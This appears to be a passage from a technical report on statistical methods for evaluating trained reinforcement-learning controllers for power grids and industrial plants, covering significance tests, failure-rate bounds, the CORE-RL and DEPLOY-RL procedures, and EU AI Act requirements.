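### Five runs of 50 episodes

With the variances in the earlier invented example, 250 results from five controllers, 50 episodes each, contain about as much information on the algorithm's average as 15 independent results. If two identical algorithms each had five training runs evaluated on the same 50 scenarios, a statistical test that treated all the scores as independent would find a significant difference more than 60% of the time.

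Rice and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained KEEP. The defender normally checks whether an agent is still busy before giving it another command. The team trained versions with and without this check, using four training seeds for each, and tested them on the same 100 scenarios. After 400 updates, the version with the check was ahead for all four seeds, by an average of 249.8 points. For every seed, the interval calculated from the 100 episodes excluded zero. But the team had only four independent results on whether the check improves training. The interval across the four seeds runs from −0.4 to 500.0, which includes zero. An exact sign test, which counts only how many seeds favor each version, gives a p-value of 0.125.

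In PowerZooJax, Pan and colleagues train five controllers per task and test each on 10 to 50 episodes. They correctly average each controller's results across episodes before calculating a 95% interval from the five averages, so the number of episodes can't make the interval misleadingly narrow.

The remaining weakness is that they calculate the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed values and records how much the average changes. With only five values, a basic bootstrap interval is about 37% narrower than one from the $t$-distribution. If run scores were normally distributed, the bootstrap interval would contain the true average only about 85% of the time. If all five controllers face the same days, the interval also leaves out the variation between days, so it applies only to those days.

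Some of the benchmark's differences are large enough that these problems hardly matter. On the transmission task, PPO cut operating costs to £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a rule that switches on the cheapest generators first. But PPO broke line limits in 36% of evaluations. A version trained with penalties for violations reduced this to 6%, with operating costs of £3.50 million a day. Pan and colleagues report both costs and violations; if they had reported only costs, plain PPO would look like the clear winner.

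### Choosing a test

A comparison of algorithms should start from one average score per training run. Welch's test divides the difference between the two algorithms' averages by its standard error,

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations between runs and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. It works well when scores are roughly normal.

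A permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If two algorithms produce the same distribution of scores, the labels on the runs are arbitrary. The researcher reassigns the labels in every possible way, recalculates the difference each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each algorithm there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 10%. For paired scores, the researcher tries every combination of signs for the differences instead. The six differences in the earlier table are all positive, and only two of the 64 combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 3%.

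The two tests can disagree when a run fails. Suppose algorithm A scores 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, and algorithm B scores 15, 78, 79, 81 and 82. The averages differ by 17 points. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.26, because the failed run makes B's true average very uncertain. The permutation test gives 0.04, because only 10 of the 252 ways to assign the labels produce a difference at least this large. The permutation result is evidence that the score distributions differ, but it does not establish how far apart the averages are. Readers need all ten scores to see that a single failed run caused the disagreement.

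For claims that cover both new training runs and new scenarios, a two-level bootstrap is more suitable:

1. Draw a new set of runs from each algorithm's runs at random, allowing repeats, with as many draws as there were runs.
2. Draw a new set of scenarios in the same way, and use this one set for every controller.
3. Average the chosen runs over the chosen scenarios and subtract one algorithm's average from the other's.
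4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

The first step resamples trained controllers and keeps each controller's scores together, which preserves the effect of its training run on all of them. The second step resamples scenarios and uses the same ones for every controller, so the scores stay paired. Without the second step, the interval applies only to the tested scenarios. A conventional controller needs no resampling in the first step because it isn't trained. If the scenarios are neighbouring days with similar weather, the researcher should resample weeks or longer blocks instead of single days.

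Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default because scores are often far from normally distributed, but Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm and tested for a difference between them, so any difference they found was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above the intended 5%. Welch's test is therefore the safer choice with five or ten runs, and either method is usually acceptable with 20 or more. Neither method can account for a rare failure that didn't occur in any of the sampled runs.

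Whichever method a team uses, the interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value because it shows whether the difference is large enough to matter. P-values are also easy to misread. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 may be wrong as much as 26% of the time.

### Many comparisons

False positives accumulate as a team makes more comparisons. With four algorithms there are six pairs to compare. If all four were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 26%. CRAX has eight algorithms and 24 versions of its tasks, which makes 672 pairwise comparisons. If all eight algorithms were equally good, about 34 of these comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level.

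The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with six comparisons each p-value has to be below 0.83%. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but detecting a difference of one standard deviation then requires about 24 runs per algorithm instead of 16. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by six, the next smallest with 5% divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

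Planning a few statistical tests is often better than running many and correcting for multiple comparisons. A team with one new algorithm can test it against PPO and the best conventional controller, and report all other comparisons without significance tests. The team should choose those two comparisons before seeing the results.

### What to report

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results from CAGE Challenge 4 and found that none gave enough detail to show that its scores were comparable. One paper listed scores from a system with seven defending agents beside scores from systems with the standard five. Another used ± for the spread between three large batches of episodes, which was 1.42 points for KEEP. Elsewhere, ± meant the spread between single episodes, which is tens of points. Rice and colleagues' checklist covers the exact controller, the sampling and spread,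 the scoring rule and scenario, the attacker, and the method of counting actions. The version below extends it to infrastructure controllers in general.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The measure, the conditions covered and the smallest difference that matters |
| Controllers | Code version, a fingerprint of the weights file, and whether the weights are a released copy or a retraining |
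| Seeds | Which seeds varied: training, environment or action choice |
| Numbers | Training runs, scenarios and repeats, and how the team chose them |
| Action mode | Random choice from the learned probabilities, or always the most probable action |
| Selection | The tuning budget for every method, and the rule for choosing settings, checkpoints and runs |
| Scenarios | Source, dates, fault rates, type of attacker and simulator version |
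| Scores | The average of every run, including failed and unfinished ones |
| Spread | What each ± describes: runs, scenarios, episodes or uncertainty about a mean |
| Differences | The interval for each difference, the pairing and the number of comparisons |
| Action counts | Whether they include commands that the simulator rejected |

The next table shows how to report the results, using an invented comparison. The PPO scores are the 20 from the earlier example with three failures. The team tests every controller once on each of the same 100 held-out winter weeks, and the controller always takes its most probable action. Only the training seed varies between runs, and the team keeps the last checkpoint of each run. It decided in advance to count a run as failed if its average survival was below 50%. The intervals apply to new training runs tested on these 100 weeks.

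| Controller | Average of every run (% of time survived) | Mean | Failed runs | Difference from rules (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11 | 11.0 | not trained | −61.0 |
| Tuned rules | 72 | 72.0 | not trained | 0 |
| PPO | 5, 8, 11, 74, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 82, 83, 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90 | 70.8 | 3 of 20 | −1.2 (−14.0 to 11.6) |
| New algorithm | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 74, 74, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 77, 78, 79, 80, 81 | 74.5 | 0 of 20 | +2.5 (0.8 to 4.2) |

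The new algorithm beats the rules on average, and the interval for the gain still excludes zero after a correction for three comparisons widens it to 0.4 to 4.6 points. The gain is probably smaller than the 4 points that the team considered important. The new algorithm's average lead over PPO is 3.7 points, but the interval runs from −9.2 to 16.6, so it is unclear which has the higher average. The interval is this wide because PPO failed three times, while its other 17 controllers average 81.9, which is higher than the score of the new algorithm's best controller.

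## Deciding whether one trained controller is reliable enough

In the invented comparison, three of PPO's 20 controllers failed, but a utility that installed one of the other 17 needs to know only how often its own controller will fail. It can't learn this from the algorithm's average. Suppose an algorithm's controllers fail in 1% of weeks on average. Every controller might have a failure rate of 1%, or nine in ten might have a rate of 0.1% and the tenth a rate of 9.1%, which is almost five failed weeks a year. The algorithm's record is a sensible first guess, but the utility can find out which kind of controller it has only by testing the one it installed.

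### How many episodes without a failure are enough

The tester first defines failure as a yes-or-no event, such as any week in which customers lose power. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent, the number of failures $X$ in $N$ episodes follows a binomial distribution. After $k$ failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which so few failures would be just barely plausible:

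$$P(X \le k \mid p_U) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures falls as $p$ rises, so it is below 5% if the true rate is above $p_U$. The bound is therefore too low in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate or sample size. The usual normal approximation is unsuitable because it gives an interval of zero width after a test without failures.

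With no failures, the sum has only one term, so

$$(1-p_U)^N = \delta, \qquad p_U = 1-\delta^{1/N}, \qquad N = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_U)}.$$

The table gives the number of independent episodes needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below each limit.

| Failures seen | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

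If each episode is a week, 2,995 episodes amount to more than 57 years. But a limit of 0.1% is not too strict for a power grid, because a controller that fails in 1% of weeks has a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year, and even at 0.1% the chance is 5%. A controller that completed all 52 test weeks of the 2022 L2RPN competition could still have a failure rate of up to 5.6%, or almost three weeks a year.

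A short test also rejects many good controllers. One with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 weeks without a failure. A test that runs for 153 weeks and allows up to three failures supports the same claim, that the failure rate is below 5%, and this controller would pass it 93% of the time.

The tester has to choose the number of episodes in advance. A tester who plans 59 weeks but extends the test to 93 if there is one failure will pass a controller with a true failure rate of 5% about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

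### Selected, retrained and updated controllers

Choosing a controller for its clean record weakens this evidence, just as choosing the best of several runs inflates its score. Suppose a company trains 20 controllers that all fail in 5% of weeks, tests each on a separate set of 59 weeks, and installs one that had no failures. Each controller has a 4.8% chance of a clean record, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will have one. A second clean record for the chosen controller, on 59 new weeks, would restore the 95% confidence. Without a new test, the company would have to divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 candidates, which raises the requirement to 117 clean weeks for each.

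Retraining produces a new controller, so the evidence about the old one no longer applies. When Rice and colleagues retrained the network defender KEEP, one of the new versions scored about 125 points worse than the released one. Smaller changes can also matter, because additional training changes the weights and a new threshold for consulting the neural network changes which situations it has to handle.

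A company that plans to retrain every year also needs to know how often the algorithm produces a bad controller. The same formula applies, with training runs in place of episodes. If all ten runs produce good controllers, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad ones is $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs are bad, the company would need 59 runs that all produce good controllers. It would still need to test each new controller.

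### CORE-RL and the buyer's test

A buyer often can't inspect a controller's weights or training, because the vendor keeps them secret. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that only requires sending observations to the controller and receiving its actions.

An episode counts as a failure if the controller misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a limit $d$ set by the buyer. A controller therefore can't pass by ending episodes early to avoid violations. The tester runs the controller first under normal conditions and then with several combinations of measurement and action errors, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate for each combination. A combination passes if this bound is at most 5%, and the passing combinations make up the controller's safe operating range.

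GS and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant", a car and a simpler "point" robot. They trained one controller per robot with each of four algorithms, making 12 in total. The two Lagrangian versions adjust a penalty during training to keep the average safety cost near a limit. The table gives the share of 10,000 episodes that failed under normal conditions with a budget of 100, followed by the upper bound.

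| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% (99.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) | 10.6% (11.3%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% (81.8%) | 13.7% (14.5%) | 7.8% (8.4%) |
| TRPO | 99.9% (99.9%) | 19.7% (20.6%) | 12.3% (13.1%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% (1.0%) | 4.6% (5.1%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |

Of the 12 controllers, only the TRPO-Lagrangian ones for the ant and the point robot passed the test. Combining task and safety failures in one measure made a difference. The ant's TRPO controller failed its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. The car's TRPO-Lagrangian controller would have passed separate tests of task and safety, with upper bounds of 2.0% and 3.4%, but the two kinds of failure together put it just over the limit.

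That last rejection was very close. The bounds have 90% confidence for all nine noise settings jointly, so each one is stricter than an ordinary 90% bound. An ordinary bound would have been about 4.9%, and the car controller would have passed. The same controller did pass when the team added random errors of 5% or 10% to its actions, with observed failure rates of 4.4% and 4.35%. Larger errors are unlikely to have made it safer, and differences this small can occur by chance even with 10,000 episodes.

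Measurement errors did far more damage. Normally distributed errors scaled to 5% of each measurement's range raised the point robot's failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9% and the car's from 4.6% to 74.1%. Uniformly distributed errors of 5% raised the point robot's failure rate to 25.2%, but its controller passed at every setting of a supposedly adversarial disturbance of up to 6%. A real adversary should do at least as much harm as random errors of a similar size. The adversarial disturbance was therefore either weak or on a different scale, so passing it is poor evidence of resistance to attack.

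Whether a controller is reliable enough also depends on the safety budget. The Lagrangian algorithms trained with a cost limit of 25, but the test used a budget of 100. Lowering the test budget to 25 raises the upper bound for the ant's TRPO-Lagrangian controller, averaged over the nine adversarial settings, from 3.2% to 79.5%. A utility has to set this budget before it sees the results, based on what its equipment and customers can tolerate.

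For average reward, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that rewards lie between known limits $a$ and $b$. The true average is then, with the chosen confidence, at least

$$\hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The point robot's controller averaged 21.7, but the lower bound was 300 below that, at −278. The margin is this wide even after 10,000 episodes because the range between the limits is about 20,000, as the published figures imply. The same margin is tolerable for the ant, whose controller averaged 2,881.

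The experiment shows a buyer how reliable each of these 12 controllers is in simulation. It can't establish that TRPO-Lagrangian is the best algorithm, because it includes only one training run per algorithm.

### DEPLOY-RL and calibration on other controllers

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use experience with many controllers to judge a new one. Their procedure approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. This can be a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback device, or model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using a model of the plant.

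The company first writes a "contract" that states the conditions the plant will face, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% here), the risk of a wrong approval (10%) and the fallback. In the experiments, the contract specifies a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. Each simulation receives a score, which is lower when safety violations are more frequent, the worst outcomes (measured by CVaR) are more severe or recovery takes longer. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

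Next, a search program looks for the boundary between conditions the controller can handle and conditions it can't. After 50 initial simulations, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score $\mu(x)$ at any condition $x$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. It then simulates the condition with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -|\mu(x)-0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are likely under the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. The search therefore concentrates on uncertain conditions that are near the boundary and likely to occur. It used 152 simulations per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the competing methods. These simulations can't go directly into a Clopper–Pearson bound, because the program deliberately chose difficult conditions.

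A neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk $\hat p$. To find out how far to trust this prediction, Jang and colleagues use 500 other controllers, the calibration set, whose failure rates they measure on fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. A controller gets the label $y=1$ if it fails in more than 5% of these scenarios and $y=0$ otherwise. The prediction error is

$$s = \max(0,\; y-\hat p),$$

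which counts only underestimates of risk. The safety margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The procedure approves a new controller if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p > 0.05$, and otherwise abstains.

If the new controller is drawn in the same way as the calibration controllers, the probability that its error is larger than $q$ is at most 10%. An approved controller has $\hat p \le 0.05-q$, so if it is unsafe, its error is at least $0.95+q$, which is larger than $q$. The probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved is therefore at most 10%.

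However, the margin $q$ is zero if at least 451 of the 500 calibration controllers are safe, because every safe one has an error of zero. The calibration then adds no caution. The guarantee still holds, but only because so few controllers were unsafe.

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure, DEPLOY-RL, on a simulator of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. In the main results, an average of 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. It reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, against 79.8% for that competitor. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% of approved controllers were unsafe. When the team adjusted all methods to decide in 85% of cases, 4.8% of the controllers approved by DEPLOY-RL were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for Straddle, a method missing from the main results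 table. This reduces the lead over the closest competitor from 4.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

The guarantee and the headline figure measure different probabilities. The guarantee limits $P(\text{approved and unsafe})$, a share of all controllers, while the 4.4% is $P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved})$, a share of the approved ones. They are related by

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{P(\text{approved and unsafe})}{P(\text{approved})}.$$

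If the procedure approved only 20% of controllers, the guarantee would allow half of those to be unsafe. The 88.6% also counts rejections, so the share approved can't be calculated from it. Even if every definite decision had been an approval, the guarantee would allow up to 11.3% of approved controllers to be unsafe. The 4.4% is an experimental result, and the theorem does not guarantee it for another plant.

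The assumption about how the new controller is drawn, which statisticians call exchangeability, is also doubtful. The calibration controllers came from 18 combinations of training settings, with 28 seeds each. A controller trained with a new seed and a randomly chosen one of these combinations nearly satisfies the assumption. One trained with a different combination doesn't, because the pool has only 18 examples of how settings affect risk, regardless of the number of seeds. Jang and colleagues call the pool a practical approximation and acknowledge that selecting a controller breaks the assumption. But a company would normally select its best controller. If it tests ten candidates with the procedure, the guarantee allows up to one wrong approval on average, and the company might install that controller.

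For a single controller, a direct test is simpler than DEPLOY-RL and makes fewer assumptions. If the controller fails in no more than two of 152 episodes drawn at random from the contract, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that particular controller's failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 80% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% would pass only 16% of the time. DEPLOY-RL is better suited to a company that assesses hundreds of similar controllers and can spread the calibration work across them.

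### What can make a bound wrong

Both methods require independence, and repeated tests on the same weeks are not independent. Lehna and colleagues tested each agent on 24 weeks with 30 seeds, for 720 episodes. If a controller had completed all 720, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.4% on its failure rate. But if the week alone decides whether a controller fails, there are only 24 independent results and the bound is 11.7%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, and a test without failures can't show where, because it can't show whether failures cluster in particular weeks. A cautious tester counts weeks rather than episodes. Even weeks may not be fully independent, because consecutive ones can share a heatwave or a damaged line.

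As in the earlier storm-week example, the result also depends on the assumed mixture of conditions. A controller that fails in 0.1% of normal episodes and 15% of stressful ones meets a 5% limit if 30% of episodes are stressful (4.6% fail overall), but not if 40% are (6.1%). If the assumed mixture is wrong, running more episodes from it makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not correct the error.

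Simulator error sets another limit that extra simulation can't reduce. If $m$ is the share of real weeks in which the controller fails although the simulator would show a success, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + m.$$

After 2,995 simulated weeks without a failure, the first term is below 0.1%, but if $m$ could be 1%, the real failure rate could be 1.1%. To show directly that $m$ is below 1%, a company would need 299 independent real weeks, or almost six years, without such a disagreement. Developers therefore rely on indirect checks. Jang and colleagues compared the paper-mill simulator with held-out production records, including how measurements varied over time and responded to sudden changes. Such checks can reveal a poor simulator, but ordinary records contain few of the emergencies in which a grid or plant would fail.

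Conditions can also change after the test. When Jang and colleagues changed the operating conditions by 10% from those in the contract, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% change, the share was 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. When they transferred the procedure from one plant to the other, it was 12–15%. After a new wind farm or a change in demand, a utility would need to check whether its old test still applies to its grid.

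### What fallback controllers and staged trials add

A fallback controller can prevent some of the learned controller's failures. If the learned controller would fail on its own with probability $p$, a monitor detects the problem in time with probability $c$, and the fallback then prevents the failure with probability $r$, the remaining failure rate is $p(1-cr)$, plus any failures caused by unnecessary switching. With $p=1\%$, $c=80\%$ and $r=90\%$, the rate drops to 0.28% before adding failures from unnecessary switching.

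The fallback needs testing as well. In Jang and colleagues' results, the failure measure was 22.3% for PID alone and 11.2% for robust MPC, a cautious form of model predictive control, though their fallback was a stricter version of robust MPC. On a power grid, doing nothing is a poor fallback, since the grid in the 2022 competition typically failed within a day without intervention. A fallback may also have to take over in a state it would never have reached by itself. The most useful test therefore runs the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback together and counts their combined failures.

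Jang and colleagues also recommend shadow mode, in which the trained controller proposes actions while the existing controller still runs the plant. Ali and colleagues used it for hotel cooling valves. Engineers can check whether real measurements resemble the simulated ones and how often the trained controller proposes something an operator would reject. They can't observe the consequences of those proposals, because the plant doesn't carry them out. A company can learn about the consequences in a limited trial, for example on one building or in a mild season, with an operator ready to take over.

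Such trials are too short to establish that failures are rare. Thirteen successful weeks give an upper bound of 21% on the weekly failure rate, and a full year gives 5.6%. The trials are mainly useful for exposing errors that affect many weeks, such as a wrongly scaled sensor or an unexpected delay, before the controller can do much harm.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure among these. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software meant only to optimise performance or automate a task does not have a safety function. A controller that only saves cooling energy might therefore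 fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

The amendment also postponed the rules for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then must follow the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision on existing systems does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a new training run with the same design would count as a significant change.

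According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no maximum failure rate, number of test episodes or confidence level.

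It also does not require evidence from several training runs. That is reasonable when a provider sells one fixed controller and has tested it thoroughly. But if the provider retrains the controller during its lifetime, the duty to perform consistently could be a reason to test each new version. Evidence on how much performance varies between training runs would help to plan those tests.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month. The rest were still in development, so providers had no officially recognised standard for demonstrating robustness.
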